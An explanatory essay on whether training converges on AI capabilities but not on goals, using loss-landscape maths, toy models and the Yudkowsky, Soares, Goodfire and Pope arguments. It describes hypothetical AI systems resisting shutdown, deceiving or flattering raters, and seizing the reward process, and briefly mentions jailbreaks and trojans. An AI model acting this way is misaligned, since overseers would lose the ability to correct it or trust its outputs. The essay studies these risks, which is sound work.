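# Convergent capabilities and non-convergent alignment as a claim about loss landscapes

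## Loss landscapes, basins and attractors

Some AI safety researchers hold that many different ways of training a system lead to the same general abilities, while nothing comparable draws the system's goals towards the ones its developers want. If they are right, ordinary training produces capable systems by default, but producing aligned ones takes precise effort. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares wrote that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", and that alignment has no well of similar strength.

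In this debate, capabilities are what a system can do, such as predict, reason, plan and carry out tasks. Alignment is the degree to which its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, including in situations it was not trained on. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an "attractor" is a state, or a set of states, that a process ends in from many starting points. Training a neural network is such a process, so one can ask how literally the term applies.

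### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss, a single number for how badly the network does on its training data. With $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ and a correct output $y_i$, the usual loss is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

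Here $\theta$ denotes all the network's weights, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the penalty on example $i$ for the difference between the network's output for $x_i$ and the correct output $y_i$.

The smallest possible case has one weight and one example. The network multiplies its input by $w$, and the only training example has input 1 and correct output 3. With a squared penalty, the loss is $(w-3)^2$, a bowl-shaped curve with its bottom at $w=3$. The gradient is the slope of this curve, $2(w-3)$. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by subtracting the slope times a small number called the step size, or learning rate. If the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −6 and the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves the weight to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after thirty steps the weight is within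 0.004 of 3.

Real networks follow the same rule with many more weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write this rule as $\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes, one for each weight. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the data, which makes the path noisy. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

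The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. With one weight it is a curve, and with two it is a surface with hills and valleys. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, usually far more than they need to fit their data. Good solutions then tend to be connected, rather than lying in separate bowls divided by ridges as the two-weight picture suggests. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that paths of near-zero loss connect the end points of separate training runs, and they prefer to describe wide valleys rather than discrete basins. No single point on a valley floor is an attractor with a sizeable basin of its own. The attractor is the whole floor, which does not by itself determine where on it a given run stops.

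A large language model goes through several rounds of this. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and the loss is high wherever the network gave the actual next word a low probability. Post-training is everything they do to the network afterwards. Some of it is fine-tuning, which repeats the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Some of it is reinforcement learning, which need not have a correct output to copy. The model produces an answer or a whole course of action, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. Each round has its own loss (in reinforcement learning, roughly the negative of the expected reward) and therefore its own landscape, and it starts from the weights of the previous round.

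The same round of post-training can change both a model's capabilities and its alignment. Developers do much of their deliberate work on a model's conduct at this stage, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes post-training as a growing source of ability too. Capabilities therefore can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

### Three things people call a basin

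Strictly, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in a given attractor. For the bowl $(w-3)^2$, with a small step size, the basin is the whole line. For messier systems, Lundström (2017), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, estimates the basin's size by starting the system from many different states and measuring the fraction of runs that return to the attractor. This fraction depends on which starting states one tries. For a neural network, the natural choice is the small random weights that training begins from, and a basin that covers nearly all of those might still be a tiny part of the space of all possible weights.

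Machine-learning papers also use "basin" for the region around a trained network's weights within which they can move before some measured score drops, and "basin width" for the size of that region. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* uses the term in this sense. It reports that larger models withstand larger random changes to their weights with nearly identical performance, until at some distance their abilities collapse. Measuring this kind of basin requires only changing the weights and testing the result, with no further training, whereas measuring a basin of attraction requires running the process from each new point to see where it ends.

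A minimum with a narrow surrounding region is sharp, and one with a broad region is flat, though *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) points out that researchers have no commonly agreed definition of flatness. Sharpness has no necessary connection with the size of a basin of attraction. Consider a loss with one weight, confined to values between 0 and 10, whose graph is a series of straight lines through these points:

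| Weight | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

A sharp minimum can have a larger basin of attraction than a flat one. For example, the loss for a single weight between 0 and 10 might have a narrow slot at 1, with ground that slopes gently towards it from both sides, and a flat floor from 8.5 to 10. If the weight moves downhill in very small steps, every start below 8 ends in the slot and every start above 8 ends on the floor, so a start drawn evenly from the whole range reaches the slot four times in five. Shifting the weight by 0.1 from the slot raises the loss from 0 to 1, while a weight at 9.25 can move by 0.7 in either direction without raising the loss.

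Lundström illustrates the converse point with a picture of three balls resting on three stands. The stands have exactly the same shape close to the ball but differ further out, so a purely local measurement would rank all three balls as equally stable, even though their basins of attraction differ in size. *On the Strength of Attractors in a High-dimensional System* describes some attractors that have large basins but can be upset by a very slight disturbance, because they lie close to their basin's edge.

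The two senses get mixed for a practical reason. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) explains that finding the exact edge of a basin of attraction is close to impossible in a space of very many dimensions. Some work has therefore used the curvature at the bottom to estimate the volume of the whole basin, which is reasonable if the surrounding landscape is one smooth bowl but would give the wrong answer in the example above.

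Training does create some link between flatness and basin size, through the step size $\eta$. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl with curvature $\lambda$ (the rate at which the slope changes), one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. The distance shrinks only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, a minimum with a curvature above 20 is not an attractor, because the weight overshoots by more at each step. Huang and Deng describe how gradient descent on the full data set tends to drive a network's sharpness up to about this limit, while the noise from small batches usually holds it lower. So flatness has some influence on where training ends up, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that flat regions have large basins of attraction.

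Sharpness is also an imperfect description of what a network does, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $a$ and $b$, and is trained to output 1 for the input 1. The loss is $(ab-1)^2$, and every pair with $ab=1$ computes the same function. The largest curvature at such a point is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$, a fiftyfold difference. Huang and Deng note that in common kinds of deep network, too, rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing any output. A claim about how "wide" a capability or a safety property is may therefore partly reflect how the weights are scaled.

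The third use of the word is looser. When Soares writes of an attractor well, he means that many different training scenarios teach the same lessons. These scenarios don't share one landscape. Each combination of data and loss has its own, and networks of different sizes have different weights, so a point on one landscape may have no counterpart on another. The scenarios can therefore converge only on a property that very different sets of weights can share, such as skill at reasoning. Optimists about alignment have their own version. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that an AI that learns human values will converge to full alignment if it starts out sufficiently aligned. The AI's grasp of human values changes through its own continued learning, which need not be gradient descent on any loss its developers wrote down. Such arguments are about processes other than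 descent on a loss landscape, though diagrams of wells and basins can make them look like results about loss landscapes. Measurements of sharpness neither support nor refute them without some further step.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Low training loss does not determine what a network has learned. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, describes a hypothetical model whose training problems on logarithms nearly always had answers beginning with the digit 2. Suppose every training problem is to find the base-10 logarithm of a number between 100 and 999, so the first digit of the answer is always 2. The logarithm of 150, for example, is 2.176, and that of 400 is 2.602. A model could fit this data by computing the logarithm, or by computing only the digits after the decimal point and always writing a 2 in front. Both rules have a training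 loss of zero. For the logarithm of 5,000, the first rule gives 3.699, which is right, and the second gives 2.699.

The number 5,000 is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the situations in training. Behaviour there depends on which of the rules the network learned, and the training data cannot determine that. It is determined by the inductive bias, which is whatever makes training reach one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the step size or the noise in the batches.

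Much of what theorists know about inductive bias concerns simplicity. Simon and colleagues report that networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. They also report that, in the settings theorists have analysed, smaller starting weights, greater depth and noisier batches strengthen a related tendency to learn some components of a task before others. This is encouraging for the logarithm case if the honest calculation is the simpler rule. The implications for goals are less clear, because other rules may be just as simple as the intended one, and "simple" itself needs a definition. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers one.

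Details that look minor can also change the bias. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a fixed network of three neurons. They change only a constant that multiplies the learner's output. With a constant of 0.1, the learner's weights grow and line up with the three directions that matter in the fixed network. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly change, although the loss still falls. They also cite work finding that such small changes can lead training to fundamentally different classes of solution.

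### Alignment as a second property of the weights

The height of a point on the loss landscape represents only its training loss. Alignment is another property of the weights, and training loss may or may not track it. Picturing alignment as a valley that training either finds or misses can therefore mislead.

Suppose a toy model with two weights scores possible answers and gives the one with the highest score. The score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and $x_2$ is 1 if a human rater would believe it and 0 otherwise. The developers want the model to score answers by whether they are true. In their training data, every good answer is both true and believable and has a target score of 1, so the squared-error loss is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$.

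This loss is zero all along the line $w_1+w_2=1$. At $(1, 0)$, the score depends only on truth, so a persuasive falsehood scores 0. At $(0, 1)$, it depends only on what the rater would believe, so the same falsehood scores 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts here, so a run from $(0, 0)$ stops at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a run from $(0.6, 0)$ stops at $(0.8, 0.2)$. Soares calls the goal of a capable system a "free parameter", something that can vary while capability stays the same. Position along this line is about the simplest example.

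The line depends on the data, however. If we add one true answer that the rater would doubt, and give it the correct score of 1, only $(1, 0)$ still has zero loss, so training now leads to the setting the developers wanted. If we instead add a persuasive falsehood that fools the rater into giving it full marks, only $(0, 1)$ has zero loss, and better optimisation makes the model worse by the developers' own standard.

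Capability is also distinct from height on the landscape. A network could in principle have a low loss at predicting text and still be unable to plan a week's work. The claim of convergent capabilities must therefore be that low loss and capability go together across most of the losses anyone would use. The Goodfire essay states that general capabilities lower very many kinds of loss, while alignment does not.

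## The case that training converges on capabilities but not on goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of this argument in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that very capable AI will kill everyone. He writes that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he worries that developers can't train a system on situations in which a mistake would be fatal, so whatever alignment they produce under safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Capabilities have to carry over too. He expects that they will and that alignment won't, for reasons he gives in entries 21 to 23.

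### Reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Questions about the world have close to a single right answer. A learner with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase. Gradient descent then corrects the belief, along with any fault in how the learner forms beliefs. Goals have no single right answer, because very many of them are consistent, and an agent could reflect on any of these at length without finding a reason to drop it.

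Suppose two agents can each pull the levers of two machines. The left machine pays out 70% of the time and the right one 30%, and every payout is one red token and one blue token. One agent wants red tokens and the other wants blue. After each pull of the left lever, an agent moves its estimate $p$ of that machine's payout rate a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the result, which counts as 1 for a payout and 0 for nothing. On average, the update is

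$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \eta(0.7 - p)$$

so the expected gap between the estimate and 0.7 shrinks with every pull, whatever the estimate was at the start. Both agents end up with roughly the same estimate and the same habit of pulling the left lever. They still want different things, and no payout gives either of them a reason to change.

Unlike the machines, a training loss can shape an agent's goals. But if developers want an agent that collects red tokens and reward it for each one, an agent that wants blue tokens gets the same reward, because every machine in training gives out both colours together. The difference appears only when the agents meet a machine that gives out one colour. Yudkowsky's claim is about cases like this, where pursuing a goal gives low loss throughout training but not elsewhere. Developers could add a one-colour machine to the training, but that would leave open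 how many other unwanted goals still fit the loss.

A loss based on human judgement can also push training in the wrong direction. In the earlier toy model, for example, the rater gave full marks to a persuasive falsehood. Raters' errors tend to be systematic, so the rule that best predicts their ratings reproduces those errors.

In entry 22, Yudkowsky claims that a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence exists, rather than just a set of unrelated tricks, and why humans can walk on the Moon although their ancestors never practised for it. Skills generalize like this whether or not anyone wants them to. For example, any method for driving red cars will also work for blue ones. He sees no comparable core for alignment. He doesn't derive either claim from anything more basic, and his main evidence for a simple core of intelligence is a single species, humans.

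Entry 23 concerns corrigibility, a system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct, change or shut it down. An agent told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, and almost any other goal gives it the same reason to stay on. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. Suppose an agent values fetching the coffee at 1. If it values shutdown at 0, it will resist shutdown, and if it values shutdown at 2, it will try to get itself shut down. Valuing both at 1 works only while the agent is certain to get the coffee, because a 90% chance of coffee is worth 0.9 and the agent again prefers shutdown.

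On this view, corrigibility is therefore harder to train than a particular goal, because a capable agent could have many different goals but its own reasoning works against corrigibility. Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system that understands arithmetic to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 is 555. Training might succeed on familiar sums, but he expects it to fail on unfamiliar ones. The alternative is to build a system that wants what people want and so needs no off switch, but he thinks human values are too complicated for developers to get this right on the first attempt.

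### An attractor with a free parameter

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, combines these points in his picture of the attractor well. He thinks different training tasks share lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that these lessons rest on a simple logical structure. He compares them to the laws of arithmetic, which determine the result when four people pool their apples and two people divide them, as well as in countless other cases. In this picture, the well doesn't determine what a system uses the lessons for.

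The well can also undo whatever alignment the developers already have. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. It also trains them not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely. This works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to reason well far outside its training. Its training against wishful thinking holds up because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails because staying on also helps with almost any goal, and a better planner can see this.

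OpenMind could have instilled both habits by the same method. On this account, a trained habit lasts if it is useful whatever the agent wants, and is at risk if it interferes with the agent's goals. This prediction is more specific than "alignment is fragile", because some safety training makes a system more effective and should therefore survive.

Soares does not accept an AI model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't suggest that a cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. He also admits that most of the advance warning his model allows for is evidence people have already seen, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. That would be a serious weakness if the whole argument depended on a future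 leap in ability. The claim about convergence is easier to test because it concerns training in general, so researchers can look for evidence of it in existing systems.

### What it means to generalise further

The usual slogan for this view is that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and people have understood it in different ways. A later breakdown of Soares's scenario separates three claims:

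- An AI's capabilities carry over to many domains for which nobody trained it.
- Alignment methods that worked before stop working during this change.
- People fail to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't solve the problem in time.

Some versions of the argument add that abilities in all domains improve together, or that they improve in a sudden jump. Training could converge on capabilities but not on goals even if progress were gradual over decades and attentive developers intervened.

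The same breakdown suggests how old methods might stop working. A system could come to learn mainly by writing notes to itself or by searching for better ways to prompt itself. Much of its improvement would then happen outside gradient descent, and an alignment method that works by changing the weights might not affect it.

In a forum discussion, one reader pointed out that the slogan is ambiguous. The argument doesn't show that skills such as forming accurate beliefs work in a wider range of situations than traits such as honesty, though the slogan sounds as if it means that, and a system that really was honest might stay honest anywhere. The reader proposed that it instead means that developers who train an AI with human feedback on varied tasks, hoping for both general ability and robust alignment, will by default get the ability but not the alignment. This is because many other properties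 are about as simple as the alignment property they wanted and do as well in training, whereas capabilities generally have few such rivals. An advocate of the view accepted this restatement.

The claim concerns which properties training instils, and it requires the tasks to be varied and hard. In a simple environment, a network can memorise answers or pick up shortcuts, and then its abilities don't converge either. More varied data can rule out such shortcuts. For example, a single problem with a larger number, such as 5,000, counts against the rule that starts every logarithm with a 2. Varied data can also rule out unwanted goals, but only those that would produce different behaviour on the new examples. If a system behaves well because it wants good ratings, more rated examples may rule out nothing. The claim also depends on the rival goals being "about as simple" as the intended one, since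 a learner with a strong enough bias towards the intended goal would find it anyway.

A review comment on Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes how training itself could replace a system's goals. Early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together push roughly towards some goals. Updates strengthen the parts that help most with the task, which tend to be those that plan for long-term ends, so the whole network comes to behave more like them. The change could also be abrupt, as in grokking, when a network that had only memorised its training data suddenly starts to get new cases right. Either way, the slope of the loss leads towards a more coherent agent, but not towards one with the same goals as the loose collection, because the new agent stores its goals differently.

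This helps explain how growing ability could disturb a goal, which the free-parameter picture does not. If a system's goal were a separate weight with no effect on the loss, the slope in that direction would be zero, and plain gradient descent would leave the goal alone while ability improved. Early alignment training would then last. For growing ability to disturb a goal, the two have to share weights, or a new agent with its own goals has to take over from the old collection. The comment contains no experiment showing this, and its writer admits to not understanding the problem well.

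### Why general ability lowers almost any loss

The 2026 Goodfire essay is the fullest statement of the view, and its argument does not rely on a sudden leap. It starts from the premise that a training environment is never quite what its designers think it is. Labels contain errors, code has bugs, and systems find strategies that nobody considered.

A model can still gain abilities when developers make such mistakes. Suppose they want a model to memorise weather data and accidentally train it on the Spanish Wikipedia. It will be worse at reciting weather data than they hoped, but it may well know more than before. Or suppose a video game turns out to be much harder than they intended, because the model can send only one token (a word or piece of a word) per frame. The model may learn the game slowly and still get better at staying coherent over a long stretch. Even cheating can teach ability,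 since a model needs cleverness and persistence to fool a good checking program. According to the essay, the largest effect probably comes from the many small details in every line of text and every frame of a game that the developers never thought about, because general ability helps a model cope with them.

These mistakes do more harm to alignment than to capabilities. In one of the essay's examples, a system with goals built around something like human empathy works through millions of calculus problems, and uses some of its computation to wonder whether this does any good or whether its overseers think well of it. A system with a stranger goal, more compatible with doing nothing but calculus, gets a slightly lower loss. Similarly, if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere system scores worse than an agreeable one. A system that held the values its developers intended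 would pass up some opportunities to lower the loss, so training favours systems that take them.

This claim is stronger than saying that many goals fit the data equally well. The agents that wanted red and blue tokens had the same score, whereas here the intended goal scores worse than its rivals. More examples can separate tied goals, but in this case developers have to correct the training signal itself, and they may not know how. An aligned system might object to some of its maths problems, or decline to tell the graders what they most want to hear, and people might not recognise this as alignment. According to the essay, the difficulty is likely to grow as developers rely more on long tasks that leave a system a lot of freedom, because it will be harder to predict what a system with a given goal would do.

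How convincing the empathy example is depends on the size of the penalty. Gradient descent doesn't compare every possible network and pick the one with the lowest loss, and a tiny saving in computation might influence the result less than the starting weights or the noise in the batches. The essay contains no estimate of how large a difference in loss must be before it affects training. The example of the agreeable system is stronger because the raters' preference applies directly to the behaviour.

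Advocates of this view also argue that capabilities are easier to measure than alignment. Scores on maths and coding problems with checkable answers track general ability fairly well, so developers can work on raising those scores and expect ability to rise too. Advocates know of no easy measure that tracks alignment in the same way, because a capable system can work out what its developers hope to see and produce it without caring about it.

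Some people who think goals don't converge accept that language models probably understand human values, but argue that this knowledge need not guide what a model does. This answers the objection that a model has to understand human values to predict human text, so training should converge on them as it does on other facts about the world.

### Faulty skills and faulty values

The essay's other main argument is that a capable system can correct some of its own flaws, whatever its goal. Suppose the model that has learned to start every logarithm with a 2 is now used for real work. It gives the logarithm of 5,000 as 2.699. It can check this by raising 10 to that power, which gives about 500 rather than 5,000. If it misses the error there, code that relies on the figure may fail, or a simulation of a bridge may give absurd results. The model then has a reason to trace the mistake and rely less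 on its first answer next time. This works only for flaws small enough that the model can still work out what is going wrong.

Suppose developers train a model to value niceness, but the raters sometimes reward flattery. The model comes to value both doing what seems nice and making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. Later, it notices the desire for dependence in its own behaviour. This desire doesn't stop code from compiling or make a bridge fall down. The model may dislike the desire and try to change, but it will judge any change by the values it has at the time. It might drop the sycophancy, but it might also decide that it doesn't like being nice, or merge the two into a new trait that leads to entirely different goals.

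The essay describes this as self-correction towards a fixed point of the model's current goals. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. For the estimates of the two agents at the levers, the average update has one fixed point, 0.7, which the machine determines. But if an agent revises its goals by asking which goals would best serve its current ones, almost any goal is a fixed point. The agent that wants red tokens would sometimes get fewer of them if it made itself want blue ones, so it has no reason to switch.

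Real models may be less orderly than this. A model with conflicting desires has to resolve them, and according to the essay, the outcome depends on its present values and the quirks of its thinking. This makes the outcome hard to predict, but it doesn't show that the flaw will stay.

The essay allows that a model might also want the values its developers meant it to have, which would give it a reason to repair its own flaws. But the developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. Some optimists think a rough version would be enough.

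### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky, Soares and the Goodfire essay all appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, a standard called inclusive genetic fitness. It produced people who can reach the Moon but do not pursue fitness as a goal. In Soares's account, apes could not reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about fitness, but they still invented condoms. The Goodfire essay compares this with an ability that has gone wrong. A rush of adrenaline that helped people escape from tigers can ruin a maths test, and people who know this try to stay calm. They make no similar effort to bring their desire for sex back into line with reproduction.

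Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution did not train human minds the way gradient descent trains a network. Genes set up a brain that learned for a lifetime, but death erased what it had learned, and only a slight change in the mix of genes passed to the next generation. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, progress would have become some 100,000 times faster even if only one part in 10,000 of their learning survived. He thinks this explains the sudden rise of human abilities. He sees no comparable waste of learning in AI, because developers already put most of their computing power into a single large training run.

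On goals, Pope argues that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, because each brain starts afresh and learns from its own rewards and surroundings. People today did not learn in the ancestral environment and then move to the modern one, so the differences between the two groups are not an example of a trained system behaving differently once it leaves training. Pope also notes that developers can intervene when a model is learning the wrong things, whereas evolution doesn't intervene when a person is. A longer essay of his, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, makes the related point that evolution could shape learning only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole system directly.

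Pope expects alignment methods to keep working as capabilities advance. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference between any two, though he wants researchers to measure this. One critic replies that neither the methods nor the advances are very strong, and that a method that has to solve a harder problem may be more brittle. The critic also cites jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and trojans (hidden misbehaviours that a small amount of training data can plant) as signs that present methods don't work especially well even on present systems.

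Yudkowsky predicted that critics would say gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution, and he warned them against setting aside the one known case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. But we can't tell from one case which of its features caused the outcome. Other commenters have pointed out that natural selection involved no attempt to align anything, and that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution. Soares grants that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did.

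Pope's objections remove most of the analogy's value as a forecast, but it still shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce capable minds that want other things. The arguments about losses and self-repair are largely unaffected because they don't depend on a premise about evolution. For example, even if gradient descent acted directly on every choice the token-collecting agents make, it could not distinguish between agents that wanted different colours.

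### The premises

The conclusion that ordinary training produces capable systems, but not aligned ones, needs four premises:

1. General ability lowers most of the losses that developers use, and different training setups lead to similar abilities. If abilities depended heavily on the details of each setup, there would be no common attractor.
2. A capable system has something like a goal, and the same abilities can serve very different goals. A model that ran on many local habits, with no goal behind them, would not have a free parameter in Soares's sense.
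3. The training signal does not single out the intended goal. Unwanted goals may fit it equally well or, as in the agreeable system, better.
4. Inductive bias does not make up for this. If the goals that developers intend were also the ones that training finds most easily, an ambiguous signal would do little harm.

Two stronger conclusions, that small errors will last and that alignment will get worse as ability grows, each need a further premise:

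5. Once a goal is slightly wrong, neither experience of the world nor the system's own reflection tends to bring it closer to what the developers intended. Continued human correction might still do so, as long as the system accepts it.
6. Growing ability weakens alignment that is already there, either because a better planner finds reasons to avoid shutdown or because the system's goals change as it becomes more coherent. This could be false even if the other five premises are true, and early alignment training would then last.

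## The case that alignment generalises as well or corrects itself

Optimists give two answers to this argument, either of which could be true without the other. Some think that human values are easy to learn, so a system trained on human text and human ratings will judge new situations well, perhaps better than it can act in them. Others expect developers to get a system's goals slightly wrong, but think that a system close enough to aligned will help them correct the remaining errors.

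### Judging and doing

A short essay from 2024 gives five reasons to think that values are the easy part. One comes from the way developers train models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model is often just a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal state into a score:

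$$r = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_kh_k$$

Here the $h$'s are the numbers in the internal state and the $w$'s are the new weights. In a model with 8 billion weights and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, the extra layer adds about one weight for every two million already there. If so few added weights are enough to pick out good answers, the model must already represent most of what makes them good. Another optimist similarly pointed out that GPT-3, an early large language model, cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for writing summaries.

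The essay also argues that uncertainty about values is easy to handle, because a system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad. Suppose it can choose between a familiar plan worth 5 and a strange one worth anything from −100 to 20. If it chooses the familiar plan, it gives up at most 15. A system that isn't sure how to build a bridge has no such simple rule, because it has to explore to find out.

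Caution gets harder as a system considers more plans. Suppose 1,000 plans are all really worth 0, and the system's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will seem to be worth about 3.2, or about 4.9 if there are a million plans. A system that searches widely therefore needs a wide margin for error. The essay accepts that a model optimised directly against a reward model may exploit its mistakes, especially if the reward model is much weaker.

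The third argument is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. For example, it's easier to confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 than to find the factors of 8,051. People can also judge actions they don't know how to perform. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one, and an AI that learned this preference would have guidance about an ability it didn't yet have.

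But people can fail to see what is wrong with a plan even after it has been carried out, whereas multiplication exposes any wrong factor. AI systems could help people find the flaws, but a hostile system would look for cases where deceiving people is easier than exposing the deception. This help is enough only if there are hardly any such cases, and the long contest between human fraudsters and investigators suggests that there are many.

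The essay's last two arguments are about people. The first is that most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. The second is that young children know what they want in unfamiliar situations long before they can get it. These arguments are weaker because they concern people judging by their own values. A toddler who knows she wants a biscuit hasn't necessarily learned what her parents want, let alone adopted it as her own goal.

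### From knowing values to acting on them

Even if all five arguments are right, they mainly show that a system can judge outcomes well. To be aligned, it also has to act on those judgements.

A model's internal state might include one number for whether its developers would approve of an answer if they fully understood it, and another for whether a rater would approve after a quick look. A small extra layer could read off either number. But if the two agree on every training example, the training data can't determine which one guides the model's behaviour. The same problem arose with truth and believability in the earlier toy model.

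Whether good judgement leads to good behaviour also depends on how developers use the reward model. They could have the main model write a hundred answers and send users only the one with the highest score. The reward model's judgement would then determine which answer users see, even in new situations, though this would also favour answers that the reward model overrates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores change the main model's weights during training, and afterwards the model acts on whatever habits or goals those changes produced, so a reward model that generalises well could still train a model that doesn't.

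The essay's author recognises this gap. He considers it trivial to make an explicit planner plan for a particular value function, but says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in the parts of a system that act without explicit planning.

Stating the goal in concepts that the system has already learned might narrow the gap between how well capabilities and alignment generalise. Evolution had to build human drives on simple signals such as sweetness, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people had ice cream. Developers can instead describe the goal to a language model in detail. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and says that it plays a crucial role in their training. A goal built on a concept such as honesty should apply in more situations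 than one built on particular phrases or sensations, but training still has to make the system pursue honesty, not just recognise it.

### Does preference data correct a model as reality does?

Yudkowsky argued that reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals. In a 2022 discussion of this claim, some optimists replied that human preferences correct a model too. Developers work hard to produce examples of safe behaviour, and a bad answer raises the loss just as a wrong prediction does. As models improve, they can help produce more examples, until the data discourages nearly every kind of bad behaviour.

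Critics answered that training corrects a model only toward lower loss, which isn't the same as what people want. A model can improve its ratings by deceiving raters, and would improve them even more by seizing control of whatever assigns the reward.

Other optimists thought this reply treated the reward as something the system is trying to get. On their account, a reward only changes the network, by strengthening the patterns of thought that led to the rewarded action. Suppose an AI says that it hates dogs and then denies having said so, and its developers penalise the lie. The penalty weakens whatever produced the lie. The AI may learn to be honest in situations where a person would lie, or it may learn something very strange, but it need not come to want a high reward. This is a fair objection to the idea that a system trained on a flawed reward must end up pursuing that reward, but it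 leaves open what the system will pursue instead.

Developers also have to find out when their feedback is wrong. They can improve it each time they notice a problem, but noticing depends on human judgement, which has blind spots. What people say they want can differ from what they choose, from what satisfies them at the time and from what they later wish they had chosen. An optimist replied that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed. That consistency helps only if people understand what a plan would do. Debate, a method in which AI systems argue for and against a plan in front of a human judge, is meant to give people that understanding, but it still relies on the judge.

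Two participants later discussed the question in person and came closer to agreement. Both accepted that developers need some theory of what a system's behaviour reveals about it, and can't align it just by watching that behaviour and adjusting the training.

### Supervised and autonomous learning

A 2025 review of the dispute traces part of it to different assumptions about how future AI will learn. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. They think of ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on those. An AI that could do the same in any subject would keep discovering options its developers had never considered.

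Such an AI would create many of its own unfamiliar situations. If one of the earlier token-collecting agents learned to build machines, it could make one that dispensed only the colour it wanted. Its goal would be the same as before, but nobody would have seen this behaviour in training. Similarly, people have an innate interest in exploring their surroundings, which now leads some of them to stay indoors and explore the worlds of video games.

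The optimists' case is strongest for an AI that people supervise closely, because those people can say what they think of each new idea as it comes up, and the AI can ask them when it isn't sure. The pessimists are thinking of an AI that goes through many rounds of discovery by itself, so each side could be right about the kind of system it has in mind.

According to the review, an AI doing autonomous research probably could not stay aligned just by asking people questions. If it had developed its own understanding of a subject, it would have to decide what to tell them, which comparisons to draw and what to leave out. These decisions depend on the AI's values, so people's answers would depend partly on the values they were supposed to check.

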